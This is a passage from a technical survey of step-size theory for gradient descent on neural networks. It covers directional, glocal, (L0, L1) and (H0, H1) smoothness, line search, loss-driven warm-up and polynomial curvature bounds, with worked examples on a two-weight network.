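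Malitsky and Mishchenko named the nonconvex case as an open challenge, and later work covers part of it. *Simple linesearch-free first-order methods for nonconvex optimization* (2025) analyses a related step-size rule without assuming convexity. *A Simple Adaptive Proximal Gradient Method for Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) does the same for step sizes based on the current and previous iterates. The method in the second paper does not need the value of β, but its theorem assumes a globally Lipschitz gradient and so does not apply to deep networks.

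### Measuring curvature only along the step

The descent lemma needs a curvature bound only between the old weights and the new ones. Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, turn this observation into a definition. A directional smoothness function M assigns a number to each pair of points so that

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀ(v − w) + ½M(w, v)‖v − w‖²

The smallest choice of M considered is |κ|, where κ is the average curvature along the segment from wₜ to wₜ₊₁. A step from wₜ to wₜ₊₁ lowers the loss if η < 2/M(wₜ, wₜ₊₁). But wₜ₊₁ depends on η, so the natural choice η = 1/M(wₜ, wₜ₊₁) has η on both sides and must be solved for.

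With M = κ, the solution is the step size at which Armijo's condition with c = ½ holds with equality, so a line search can approximate it by trial and error. At (5, 5) on the two-weight network, this step size is about 0.0184, which moves both weights to 2.79.

For convex losses, steps that solve the equation guarantee that the loss at an average of the iterates exceeds the minimum by at most ‖w₀ − w⋆‖²/(2 Σ 1/M(wₜ, wₜ₊₁)). This bound depends on the curvature along the run's path rather than on a global β. Mishkin and colleagues also found that the Polyak step size, η = γ(f(wₜ) − f⋆)/‖∇f(wₜ)‖², achieves a similar rate for γ between 1 and 2 without requiring a solution to the equation. It requires the minimum loss f⋆, which is zero for a network that can fit its data exactly under squared loss.

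These rates require convexity, so they don't cover deep networks. Near a saddle, the gradient is small although the loss is well above its minimum, so the Polyak step is very large. With γ = 1.5, a single step from (0.01, 0.01) on the two-weight network takes both weights to 37.5 and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 988,000. Steps that solve the equation lower a nonconvex loss, but summing the decreases gives only min ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f(w₀) − f⋆)/Σ 1/M(wₜ, wₜ₊₁). As with line search, this gives a convergence rate only if the curvature along the run doesn't grow too fast.

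### Asking for the curvature in a ball

In *Non-Uniform Smoothness for Gradient Descent* (2023), Berahas, Roberts and Roosta assume access to a local smoothness oracle, which takes the current weights and a radius R and returns a Lipschitz constant for the gradient on the ball of radius R around those weights. They prove global and local convergence for a method that uses this oracle. For some convex functions with very flat minima, the method converges at a geometric rate, which no method that uses only gradients can match.

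The difficulty lies in choosing R. The constant is valid only inside the ball, so the step must not leave it. If β_R is the constant that the oracle returns, a safe choice is

η = min { 1/β_R , R/‖∇f(w)‖ }

At (5, 5) on the two-weight network, this gives 0.0059 for R = 1, 0.0088 for R = 1.5 and 0.0046 for R = 5. A small ball limits the step's length, while a large one includes high-curvature regions that the step never reaches. Berahas, Roberts and Roosta leave the best choice of R open. Their definition does not exclude deep networks, but the user has to supply the oracle. Mu and Klabjan regard choosing a radius that covers the next iterate as the key challenge. For smooth networks, a polynomial bound on the curvature in terms of the weight norms can serve as an oracle.

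### One constant far away and a smaller one near the minimum

Line search often beats a constant step size by a wide margin, although the standard theory gives both the same worst-case rate. Fox, Mishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Glocal Smoothness*, explain the difference with two constants. A loss is glocally smooth, short for globally and locally, if its gradient has Lipschitz constant β everywhere and a smaller constant β⋆ wherever the loss is within δ of its minimum. Under the PL inequality with constant μ, gradient descent with exact line search brings the gap below ε within

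(β/μ) ln((f(w₀) − f⋆)/δ) + (β⋆/μ) ln(δ/ε) steps

Suppose β = 1,000, β⋆ = 10, μ = 1 and δ = 1, with a starting gap of 100 and a target of 10⁻⁶. The bound is then about 4,700 steps, compared with 18,400 for the constant step size 1/β.

Backtracking achieves a similar rate only if the step size can grow again. A search that always starts from the last accepted value can never increase the step size, so it gains nothing near the minimum. Restarting from a large η̄ solves this but may need many trials. The version that Fox and colleagues analyse doubles the step size when a trial succeeds and halves it when a trial fails. Its bound is 1/c times the bound for exact line search, with c at most ½. Malitsky and Mishchenko's step needs no trials and has a comparable rate for strongly convex losses.

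Logistic regression fits the definition well because its curvature is at most a multiple of the loss, but the definition does not fit deep networks, which have no global β. On the two-weight network even β⋆ is infinite, because the curvature is unbounded along the minima. Fox and colleagues write that their assumptions fail for typical neural networks, though they suggest that similar conditions might hold near the training path. For general nonconvex losses, they have no way to bound the time until the loss comes within δ of its minimum. They also note that sharpness often rises during network training, whereas their theory concerns losses that become flatter near the minimum.

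### Line search on deep networks

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, reported in *Flatland*. They trained six types of network, including ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11, on four image datasets. All the main runs used full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 images, with c = 0.0001 and a search that doubles or halves the step size until it brackets the largest acceptable one.

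When the search required the loss to fall at every step, the sharpness kept rising during training and the accepted steps kept shrinking. Galli and colleagues relaxed this condition by comparing the new loss with a weighted average of past losses, which allowed the loss to rise temporarily. They proved that the gradient still tends to zero if the starting sublevel set is bounded. The relaxed search took much longer steps, and the product of step size and sharpness was very often above the classical limit of 2.

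Some of these runs failed to learn. Within about 100 steps, they reached regions where the sharpness was exactly 2/K, the lowest possible value for squared loss when the last layer has a bias, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the loss stayed near 0.09, the value for random guessing. The gradients in the hidden layers had fallen to around 10⁻⁴, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the neurons had outputs close to zero. These points were nearly stationary saddles, so the runs were consistent with the theorem even though they failed to learn. Keeping the step size below K avoided the problem. With this cap, the search often gave a lower training loss and better test accuracy than a competing method that sets its steps from the Hessian.

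In preliminary timings, a step of the relaxed search took about as long as a step of sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes two gradients per step. This held when the search halved rejected step sizes, but not when it shrank them by only 10% at a time.

### Minibatch noise

Most training uses stochastic gradients, and computing the full loss for every trial would cancel their advantage. The search can test the loss on the current minibatch instead, but a step that lowers the minibatch loss may raise the full loss. For example, suppose the training set has two examples, with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², and each step samples one of them. With η̄ = 1 and c = 0.0001, the search accepts every first trial, because that step minimises the sampled loss. The weight keeps jumping between 1 and −1, where the average loss is 1, and never settles at the minimum x = 0, where the average loss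 is ½.

This problem disappears if a single set of weights minimises the loss on every example, a condition called interpolation. Fox and colleagues prove a rate for stochastic gradient descent with line search under interpolation, but they also assume strong convexity. Galli and colleagues can extend their lower bound on the step size to minibatches, but say it is unclear whether this is enough to prove convergence.

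Malitsky and Mishchenko's step involves a similar choice. Estimating the curvature from the same minibatch as the gradient makes the update biased, while using an independent minibatch requires extra computation. Their convergence theorem for stochastic gradients assumes that every example's loss is strongly convex and has a globally Lipschitz gradient. In their tests with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images, with minibatches of 128, the biased version worked much better. It reached higher test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent at the same training loss, but it was slower early on and noisy for the first 75 epochs. They also had to tune how fast the step size could grow, so the method lost its main advantage.

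## Curvature limits that depend on the gradient or the loss

If the gradient norm or the loss bounded the curvature, gradient descent could set a safe step size from values it has already computed, instead of finding one by trial as line search does. Several such conditions have become standard since 2020. All of them fail on the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², but some hold if the weights are balanced or the loss includes weight decay.

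### A limit that grows with the gradient

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues introduced (L0, L1)-smoothness in a 2020 paper, *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*. It requires two constants such that

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖ for every w

where ‖∇²f(w)‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. The idea came from an experiment. When they trained a recurrent language model, the curvature tended to be high where the gradient was large.

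The condition covers many functions without a global β. For x⁴, the curvature 12x² is at most 16 + 4|x|³, so L0 = 16 and L1 = 1 work. For eˣ, the curvature equals the slope, so L0 = 0 and L1 = 1 are enough. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves that the convex Poisson regression loss −θ + exp(eᶿ − 1) violates the condition, because the ratio of curvature to slope grows like eᶿ.

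A safe step size follows from asking how fast the limit itself can change. Write h(w) = L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖. The gradient norm changes by at most h per unit of distance, so h grows at a rate of at most L1·h, and within a distance r of w it is at most h(w)e^(L1·r). Now take the step size

η = 1 / (4(L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖))

The step is never longer than 1/(4L1), so the curvature along it is at most e^(1/4) ≈ 1.28 times h(w). The descent lemma with this bound gives

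f(w − η∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − (5/24) ‖∇f(w)‖² / (L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖)

*Descending Everest, Part I* (Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues, 2026) states this inequality for convex losses, but the argument does not need convexity. *Improved Analysis of Clipping Algorithms for Non-convex Optimization* (Bohang Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar bound for losses that are only once differentiable, by comparing gradients at points no more than 1/L1 apart.

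This step size is a smooth form of gradient clipping, which is common in training. Clipping shortens a gradient to length c if its norm exceeds a threshold c, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Gaash, Levy and Carmon (2025), in *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L0, L1)-Smooth Functions*, give the two usual forms, which multiply a base step size by min{1, c/‖g‖} or by c/(‖g‖ + c), where g is the gradient. The step size above is the second form, with base 1/(4L0) and c = L0/L1. The two multipliers differ by at most a factor of two.

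### How fast clipped gradient descent converges

As long as the gradient norm is above ε, each step lowers the loss by at least (5/24)ε²/(L0 + L1ε). The number of steps until the norm first drops to ε is therefore at most about

4.8 (f(w₀) − f⋆)(L0/ε² + L1/ε)

According to the comparison in *Complexity analysis of trust-region methods under (α, L0, L1)-smoothness* (Diouane, Habiboullah and colleagues, 2026), this is the best known rate for general nonconvex losses of this type, up to a constant factor. For small ε, the L1 term contributes little to the bound. A constant step size must be small enough for the largest gradient norm M during the run, which makes the standard bound 2(f(w₀) − f⋆)(L0 + L1M)/ε². With L0 = 1, L1 = 10, M = 100, a starting gap of 1 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is about 53,000 steps and the constant-step bound is about 20 million.

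The clipped step requires L0 and L1, which nobody knows for a real network. Backtracking needs neither constant. Diouane and colleagues list only a slower rate for it, but the faster one follows from the inequality above. If c is at most 0.8, every trial step size up to 1/(4h(w)) satisfies Armijo's condition, so backtracking accepts either the first trial value or a step size greater than 1/(8h(w)). With a large enough first trial value, it therefore achieves the faster rate up to a constant factor. Diouane and colleagues prove the same rate for trust-region methods, which limit the length of each step and adjust the limit according to how well the previous step worked.

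For convex losses, let R be the distance from the start to a minimiser. The clipped step never increases this distance, so the gap f(w) − f⋆ is at most R‖∇f(w)‖. Putting this into the descent inequality shows two phases. At first the gap shrinks by a fixed fraction of order 1/(L1R) per step, and once it is below about L0R/L1 the usual slower decrease takes over. The total is of order

L0R²/ε + L1R ln((f(w₀) − f⋆)/ε)

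where ε is now the target for the gap. *Near-Optimal Convergence of Accelerated Gradient Methods under Generalized and (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (2025) gives this as the current rate for gradient descent. The logarithm can be large, because the starting gap can grow exponentially with L1R. Rudomanov and colleagues found that the best deterministic method using only gradients needs about √(L0R²/ε) + L1R steps, up to logarithmic factors. Their method reaches this rate by combining acceleration with a search along line segments. Their lower bound applies to plain gradient descent too, so no choice of step sizes can remove the term L1R.

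### Other functions of the gradient norm

*Convex and non-convex optimization under generalized smoothness* (Haochuan Li et al., 2023) replaces the linear limit with ‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ ℓ(‖∇f(w)‖), where ℓ is any continuous function that never decreases. For nonconvex losses, ℓ must also grow more slowly than the square of its argument.

The reason for this growth requirement is that the loss then limits the gradient. Suppose the gradient norm at w is G, and take a step of size 1/ℓ(2G). The gradient norm stays below 2G on the way, so the curvature stays below ℓ(2G), and the loss falls by at least G²/(2ℓ(2G)). It cannot fall below f⋆, so

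G² ≤ 2ℓ(2G)(f(w) − f⋆)

If ℓ grows more slowly than a quadratic, a bound on the gap also bounds G. The gradient, and therefore the curvature, is then bounded on the whole initial sublevel set. So the earlier guarantee for constant step sizes on a sublevel set applies, with its 1/T rate.

If ℓ grows faster, a bound on the loss may no longer bound the gradient or the curvature. For example, with ℓ(u) = 1 + u³, the slope of a function of one variable can increase from zero to any value while the function rises by less than 1.21.

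### A limit that grows with the loss

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, use the loss instead of the gradient. A loss is (H0, H1)-smooth if

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ H0 + H1(f(w) − f⋆) for every w

Every (L0, L1)-smooth function that is bounded below satisfies this for some H0 and H1. With ℓ(u) = L0 + L1u, the inequality for G above gives G ≤ 4L1(f(w) − f⋆) + √(2L0(f(w) − f⋆)), so a curvature limit linear in the gradient norm is also at most linear in the gap f(w) − f⋆.

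The new class is easier to work with when the loss is a sum over training examples. If each example's loss is (H0, H1)-smooth, so is their sum, and a linear change of variables also preserves the condition. For (L0, L1)-smoothness, Alimisis and colleagues construct two functions whose sum violates the condition, but one of them has no lower bound, so it could not be a training loss.

The safe step size comes from the argument for sublevel sets in the section on locally Lipschitz gradients, applied afresh at every step. At all points where the loss is at most f(wₜ), the curvature is at most H0 + H1(f(wₜ) − f⋆). A step with η below 2 divided by this number cannot leave that set, so it lowers the loss. A natural choice is

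ηₜ = 1 / (H0 + H1(f(wₜ) − f⋆))

As the loss falls, the denominator shrinks and the step size grows. Practitioners do something similar by hand with warm-up, starting training with a small step size and raising it over the first few hundred or thousand steps. The (L0, L1) condition can lead to the opposite schedule. In some training runs the gradient norm rises early on, so clipping reduces the step size while warm-up increases it.

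The derivation works for any limit that never decreases as the loss rises, whether or not it is linear. Linearity matters for the rates. Suppose the loss also satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ. Each step then lowers the gap by at least μ·gap/(H0 + H1·gap). While H1·gap is larger than H0, this is at least μ/(2H1), a fixed amount, and after that the gap shrinks geometrically. The number of steps to reach a gap of ε is at most about

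(2H1/μ)(f(w₀) − f⋆) + (2H0/μ) ln(H0/(H1ε))

With H0 = 1, H1 = 10, μ = 0.1, a starting gap of 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 20,000 steps. For a constant step size of 1/1,001, which is small enough to be safe from the start, the guarantee is about 184,000 steps. Alimisis and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with larger constants, for the more cautious step size 1/(10H0 + 20H1(f(wₜ) − f⋆)). They also prove a lower bound for constant step sizes, in which the starting gap, divided by a logarithm, multiplies ln(1/ε). In their bound for the growing step size, the starting gap appears only in the first term, so the growing step size is faster when ε is small enough.

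They prove a similar gain under a weaker form of convexity, the aiming condition. It requires ∇f(w)ᵀ(w − p) ≥ θ(f(w) − f⋆), where p is the global minimum nearest to w and θ is a positive constant. Convex losses satisfy it with θ = 1. Under the aiming condition, the number of steps is at most 40D²(H0/ε + H1)/θ², where D is the distance from the start to the nearest global minimum. Without convexity or the aiming condition, the growing step size improves the worst-case bound on the gradient norm only by a constant factor.

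The theorem for stochastic gradients assumes interpolation. It guarantees that, with high probability, some iterate comes close to the minimum, but the number of steps it requires is proportional to the number of training examples.

### Line search finds the growing step by itself

Backtracking can be run without knowing H0, H1 or f⋆. By the same sublevel-set argument, every trial step size up to 2(1 − c)/(H0 + H1(f(wₜ) − f⋆)) satisfies Armijo's condition, so the accepted step size can grow as the loss falls, provided the first trial value is large enough.

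Logistic regression on one example shows how much this can help. The loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ) has curvature at most equal to the loss itself, so H0 = 0 and H1 = 1. With η = 1/f(w), starting from w = 0, each step lowers the loss by at least 26%, so 45 steps are enough to get below 10⁻⁶. With the classical constant step size of 4, the loss after t steps is about 1/(4t), so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 250,000 steps.

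Sharan Vaswani and Reza Babanezhad Harikandeh proved gains of this kind in *Armijo line-search can make (stochastic) gradient descent provably faster* (2025). They assume that the curvature is at most a multiple of the loss, and verify this for several simple models. According to Alimisis and colleagues, their neural network example is restricted to an exponential loss, data that the network can separate perfectly, and training of the input layer only, so no two trainable weights multiply each other.

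### The valley of minima defeats every such limit

The loss ½(uv − 1)² and its gradient are zero at every point of the hyperbola uv = 1, but the sharpness there is u² + v², which is unbounded. A curvature limit that depends only on the gradient norm and the loss has the same value at all these points, so no choice of L0 and L1, of H0 and H1, or of the function ℓ can make it hold.

When the condition fails, clipping still limits the length of each step, but the step can be too long for a narrow valley. On the line u = v, the condition does hold, with L0 = 4 and L1 = 1. From (5, 5), the clipped step with these constants moves both weights to 4.83, and the run descends towards (1, 1). But at (100, 0.02), the gradient norm is 100, so the step size is 0.0024, about 12 times the classical limit of 0.0002. One step takes v to −0.22 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 265. The next step brings the loss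 down to 1.8, and the run keeps jumping across the valley.

Curvature limits based on the loss also fail for cross-entropy. If the loss is log(1 + e^(−uv)), increasing u with uv held constant leaves the loss unchanged, while the gradient grows like u and the curvature like u². The four-layer classifier that Patel and Varner used to rule out limits based on the gradient also rules out limits based on the loss. At their test points (1/n, 1, 1, n log n), the loss is close to 1/n, so it tends to zero as n increases, while the curvature grows at least as fast as n.

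Diouane and colleagues list asymmetric matrix factorisation, in which the two factors are separate matrices, among the problems that earlier work found to be (L0, L1)-smooth. This cannot be true over all weights, because the smallest problem of this type, with loss ½(uv − 1)², is not (L0, L1)-smooth. Their own theorem covers squared losses whose model is a polynomial of degree p in the weights. It bounds the curvature by a constant plus a multiple of ‖∇f(w)‖ to the power (2p − 2)/(2p − 1), provided that the gradient of the highest-degree part of the loss vanishes only at the origin. The theorem does not apply to ½(uv − 1)², because the gradient of its highest-degree part, ½u²v², is zero along both axes.

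If the two weights are the same number a, the highest-degree part is ½a⁴, the theorem applies, and the power is ⅔. *First-order Optimization Methods with Generalized Smoothness for Low-rank Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves a limit of the same kind for larger problems with tied factors, where the loss is F(XXᵀ) and F is strongly convex. Tying the factors prevents one from being large while the other is small, but the layers of ordinary networks have separate weights.

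Relative smoothness is an older idea that does cover this valley. It compares the Hessian of the loss with that of a convex reference function φ, and requires a constant c such that c∇²φ(w) − ∇²f(w) has no negative eigenvalue at any w. For ½(uv − 1)², the reference φ(w) = ¼‖w‖⁴ + ½‖w‖² works with c = 1.5. Its guarantee is for mirror descent, however, which updates the gradient of φ instead of the weights:

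∇φ(wₜ₊₁) = ∇φ(wₜ) − η∇f(wₜ)

From (5, 5) with η = 1/1.5, the first step reaches about (4.40, 4.40). Mu and Klabjan note that earlier papers proved relative smoothness for two-layer linear networks, but only for mirror descent with this kind of reference function. Their condition for plain gradient descent also uses a polynomial in the weight norms.

### Balanced weights

On the two-weight network, the part of the curvature that the loss cannot control is the imbalance between the weights. A short calculation gives, for all u and v,

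sharpness ≤ |u² − v²| + 3.5 + 3f(u, v)

If |u| = |v|, the loss is therefore (H0, H1)-smooth with H0 = 3.5 and H1 = 3. Otherwise, it is enough to add the starting imbalance to H0, because the imbalance never increases. Each gradient step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², which lies between 0 and 1 for the growing step size. From (6, 0), this gives H0 = 39.5 and a first step size of 0.024, compared with the largest usable constant step size of 0.111. From (100, 0.02), the first step size is about 0.0001, which is safe in the narrow valley. From every start, this step-size rule guarantees that the loss falls and the gradient tends to zero, although the rule's constant depends on the start.

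A deep linear network is weakly balanced if all its layers have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). It is strongly balanced if WᵢᵀWᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ for successive layers, where W₁ is the layer nearest the output. Gradient flow preserves strong balance in linear networks, but only weak balance in networks with activations such as ReLU.

Alimisis and colleagues proved that a deep linear network with squared loss is (H0, H1)-smooth on the set of strongly balanced weights. On this set, if the inputs span all directions, large weights produce a large output, so the loss grows like the weight norm to the power 2L, while the curvature grows only like the power 2L − 2. The constants can be very large because, with d input features, they contain the factor d^((L−1)²/L), which is about 32,000 for four layers and 100 features.

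Weak balance alone is not enough, even for two layers. Take the loss ‖I − W₁W₂‖², where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let W₁ have the diagonal entries a and 0 and W₂ the diagonal entries 0 and a. Both have norm a, but their product is zero, so the loss is 2 for every a. The sharpness is at least 2a² and the gradient norm is 2√2·a, so limits based on the loss and limits linear in the gradient both fail as a grows. Alimisis and colleagues can use weak balance alone only where the weights are small compared with the loss, which for L layers and data matrix X means ‖W₁‖ᴸ‖X‖ < (1 − 1/L)√f. They argue that this is typical of the start of training, when the weights are near zero and the loss is high.

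They also cover leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. That result assumes weak balance and a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of WᵢᵀWᵢ in every layer except the one nearest the input. The eigenvalue condition can hold only if no hidden layer is wider than the output layer, which excludes most networks in use. The proved curvature limit grows like the loss to the power L − 1, so it is linear in the loss only for two layers.

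The convergence theorems assume that the limit holds for all weights, but these propositions prove it only on a set of balanced weights. On the two-weight network, the shrinking imbalance closes this gap. In deeper linear networks, gradient flow keeps balanced weights balanced, but each finite step of gradient descent can disturb the balance by order η². A full proof would have to bound the accumulated error.

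### Weight decay

Weight decay removes the flat valley. With λ = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the values along uv = 1 become:

| Weights | Loss | Gradient norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| (100, 0.01) | 500 | 10 | 10,000 |

When u grows tenfold, the loss and the sharpness grow about a hundredfold, but the gradient grows only tenfold. No linear function of the gradient norm bounds the sharpness, so (L0, L1)-smoothness still fails. However, the sharpness is bounded by a linear function of the loss, since it is at most 2.5 + 20(f − f⋆) for all weights, where f⋆ = 0.095.

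Alimisis and colleagues give a similar counterexample to (L0, L1)-smoothness. Their loss is ½(uσ(v))² plus weight decay, where the activation σ, like tanh and GELU, is zero at zero and has a nonzero slope there. At the point (u, 0), the gradient again grows like u and the curvature like u². The four-layer network in *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* also violates (L0, L1)-smoothness, although its loss includes weight decay.

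For the run from (5, 5) with λ = 0.1, the step size ηₜ = 1/(2.5 + 20(f − f⋆)) changes as follows:

| Gap f − f⋆ | Step size |
|---|---|
| 290 | 0.00017 |
| 10 | 0.0049 |
| 1 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.4 |

The constant step size derived earlier from the whole starting sublevel set had to be below 0.00035. The growing step size starts at about half that limit and grows by a factor of about 2,300 during the run.

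Alimisis and colleagues proved (H0, H1)-smoothness for two-layer networks with a single output, cross-entropy loss and weight decay on both layers. The activation must have bounded first and second derivatives and be zero at zero. Tanh and GELU qualify, but softplus and the sigmoid do not. The constant H1 contains the inverse of the weight decay coefficients, so weak regularisation gives a high curvature limit and short early steps.

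The linear form does not extend to deeper networks. In a chain of three linear layers with weights 1/w², w and w, the product of the weights stays at 1 while the sharpness grows like w⁴ and the penalty only like w², so the sharpness grows like the square of the loss. With L layers, the corresponding power is L − 1. A nonlinear limit still gives a safe step size, but it makes the early steps much shorter.

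Their result for transformers covers a single attention layer that learns from examples in its prompt and is trained with weight decay. Unlike standard attention, the layer applies an activation to each attention score separately, so the result does not cover softmax. It also replaces the product of the query and key matrices with one matrix, which removes the query-key valley described earlier. The proof assumes that the variance of the loss between prompts stays below a single bound for all weights. This is a strong assumption because the predictions can grow with the weights, and the differences in loss between prompts can grow with them.

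### Measurements on language and image models

To test the condition on larger models, Alimisis and colleagues trained transformers with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They used stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.0001 and clipped gradients to length 1, so the weights moved slowly through the region near the start. They divided the change in the minibatch gradient over one step by the length of the step, because computing the sharpness at every step would have taken a lot of compute.

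For much of early training, this quotient fell roughly linearly with the loss. A convolutional network (ResNet50) and a small vision transformer (ViT-Tiny) showed a similar trend with more scatter on ImageNet-32, a set of small images.

In runs of the 70-million-parameter model with larger step sizes, the curvature fell with the loss only during about the first 20% of the total loss reduction, then began to rise. The rise began at the same loss for every step size and both initialisations tested. After that point, a limit that decreases with the loss can hold only if H0 is large enough to cover the rise, and such a limit gives little information about the actual curvature.

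The two-weight network behaves similarly when it starts from small equal weights:

| Product uv | Loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Alimisis and colleagues proved that under gradient flow from such a start, the sharpness falls until uv reaches half its target and then rises. The sharpness is 2 at the minimum, although a plot of sharpness against loss for the first half alone, where the sharpness equals √(2f), would suggest that it vanishes with the loss. The sharpness never exceeds 2 on this path, but it is unbounded over other weights with the same loss. A close fit along one training run therefore cannot establish the condition for all weights. It does suggest that a step size tied to the loss would have suited the early part of that run, and this is more credible because several step sizes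 and initialisations agree.

The measurements also differ from what the theorem needs. The condition is an upper limit, but a fitted line passes through the middle of the points. The quotient reflects the change in the gradient only along the step, and the curvature may be higher in other directions. The paper's formula also takes the two gradients from different minibatches, which adds sampling noise. The steps in these runs were at most 0.0001 long, so a difference of 0.1 between two minibatch gradients could add 1,000 or more to the quotient. Part of the downward trend could come from noise that shrinks as the loss falls.

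### A warm-up schedule driven by the loss

Since H0, H1 and f⋆ are unknown for a real model, Alimisis and colleagues tested a simpler rule that divides the scheduled step size by max{1, f/C}, where f is the current minibatch loss and C is a threshold to tune. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts with a loss near 10.8. With C = 4, the step size starts at about 37% of its scheduled value and reaches that value when the loss has fallen to 4.

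On FineWeb, this schedule performed about as well as tuned linear warm-up for all three model sizes, and both did better than no warm-up. The results for ViT-Tiny on ImageNet-32 were similar. Like linear warm-up, the schedule has one parameter to tune, but the loss determines how quickly the step size rises. These runs used Adam or AdamW, while the theorems cover only gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

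Yuxing Liu and colleagues independently studied a curvature limit that grows with a power of the loss in *Theoretical analysis on how learning rate warmup accelerates convergence* (2025). They also proved faster convergence for convex losses. According to Alimisis and colleagues, a ResNet18 image classifier in Liu and colleagues' experiments trained equally well with the loss-based schedule, with linear warm-up and with no warm-up.

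## Curvature limits that depend on the size of the weights

In the two-weight network, the sharpness along the valley of minima equals the squared norm of the weights. A curvature limit that includes the weight norm can therefore hold where limits based on the gradient or the loss fail. In August 2026, Mu and Klabjan used such a limit to derive the first convergence rate for gradient descent on fully connected networks that holds for every width, depth, dataset and starting point. The allowed step sizes are extremely small, and the guaranteed rate gets worse with every added layer.

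### What the theorem assumes

The network has at least two layers, a single output and no bias terms. Each activation function σ must have a continuous derivative and satisfy three conditions:

- |σ(z)| is at most c₀ + c₁|z|;
- the slope of σ is at most c₂ in size;
- the slope changes at a rate of at most c₃.

Tanh, the sigmoid, softplus, GELU, swish and the identity function qualify, but ReLU does not because its slope jumps at zero. Let c be the largest of these four constants, or 1 if all four are below 1. Then c is 1 for tanh, the sigmoid, softplus and the identity, and about 1.13 for GELU.

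The loss on each example must be non-negative, and its gradient with respect to the network's output must be Lipschitz with constant at most c_J. Squared error and the Huber loss meet both conditions, as does binary cross-entropy when it is applied to the raw output of a linear last layer.

These conditions all concern a function of one variable, so they are easy to check. The harder step is showing what they imply for the loss as a function of all the weights.

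### From one layer to the next

Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices, with W₁ now nearest the input, and let ‖w‖ be the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. For an input x, the network starts from h₀ = x and computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ and hₖ = σ(zₖ), for k = 1, …, L

The output is p = h_L. Back-propagation then works out how strongly p reacts to each zₖ, starting from the last layer:

δ_L = σ′(z_L) and δₖ = σ′(zₖ) ⊙ Wₖ₊₁ᵀδₖ₊₁

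where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient of p with respect to Wₖ is δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ.

Every layer has a norm of at most ‖w‖, so passing through a layer raises the power of ‖w‖ in a bound by at most one. For each quantity, the table gives the highest power of ‖w‖ in the bound on its size and in the bound on how much it changes per unit change in the weights.

| Quantity | Size | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
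| hₖ | k | k − 1 |
| δₖ | L − k | 2L − k − 1 |
| δₖhₖ₋₁ᵀ | L − 1 | 2L − 2 |

The highest powers of ‖w‖ come from the slope of the last activation, σ′(z_L). A change in the weights moves z_L at a rate of order ‖w‖^(L−1), and σ′(z_L) changes in proportion. Backpropagating this change to layer k multiplies it by L − k weight matrices, and multiplying by hₖ₋₁ adds k − 1 powers. The total power is therefore 2L − 2 for every layer.

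For an example with loss J(p), the gradient J′(p)∇p changes with the weights for two reasons. First, J′(p) changes because p does, at a rate of order ‖w‖^(L−1), and this rate is multiplied by ∇p, which is also of order ‖w‖^(L−1). Second, ∇p changes at a rate of order ‖w‖^(2L−2), and this rate is multiplied by J′(p). Because J is non-negative and its slope changes at a rate of at most c_J, |J′(p)| is at most √(2c_J J(p)), so the bound on the second contribution includes the square root of the loss.

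Keeping the norms of the two weight vectors apart throughout gives

‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ K (1 + √f(w)) P(‖w‖, ‖v‖) ‖v − w‖

where P(a, b) is the sum of all products aʲbᵏ with j + k at most 2L − 2. For two layers, P(a, b) = 1 + a + b + a² + ab + b². Mu and Klabjan call this condition double polynomial smoothness, because the polynomial contains the norms at both points. The constant is K = 8c_J c_x² m c³ᴸL³, where m is the largest layer width, counting the input dimension, and c_x is the largest entry of any input in absolute value, or 1 if that is larger.

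On the two-weight network, all of these constants except L equal 1, so K = 64. At (100, 0.01), the sharpness is 10,000 and the condition allows a curvature of about 1.9 million, so the limit is loose. Unlike the earlier limits, though, it holds everywhere.

### Removing the unknown endpoint

The limit contains the norm of v, the weights after the step, and v depends on the step size. Mu and Klabjan remove this norm by integrating along the step, as in the proof of the ordinary descent lemma. At a fraction s along a step d, the weight norm is at most ‖w‖ + s‖d‖. Replacing b with this expression turns every power of the unknown norm into powers of ‖w‖ and the step length.

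For two layers, with a = ‖w‖, the result is

f(w + d) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)ᵀd + K(1 + √f(w)) · [ ½(1 + 2a + 3a²)‖d‖² + ⅓(1 + 3a)‖d‖³ + ¼‖d‖⁴ ]

Everything on the right side except the step d is known before the step is taken. For L layers, the right side has powers of ‖d‖ from 2 to 2L, while the ordinary descent lemma has only the squared term.

The step size that follows from the general version is

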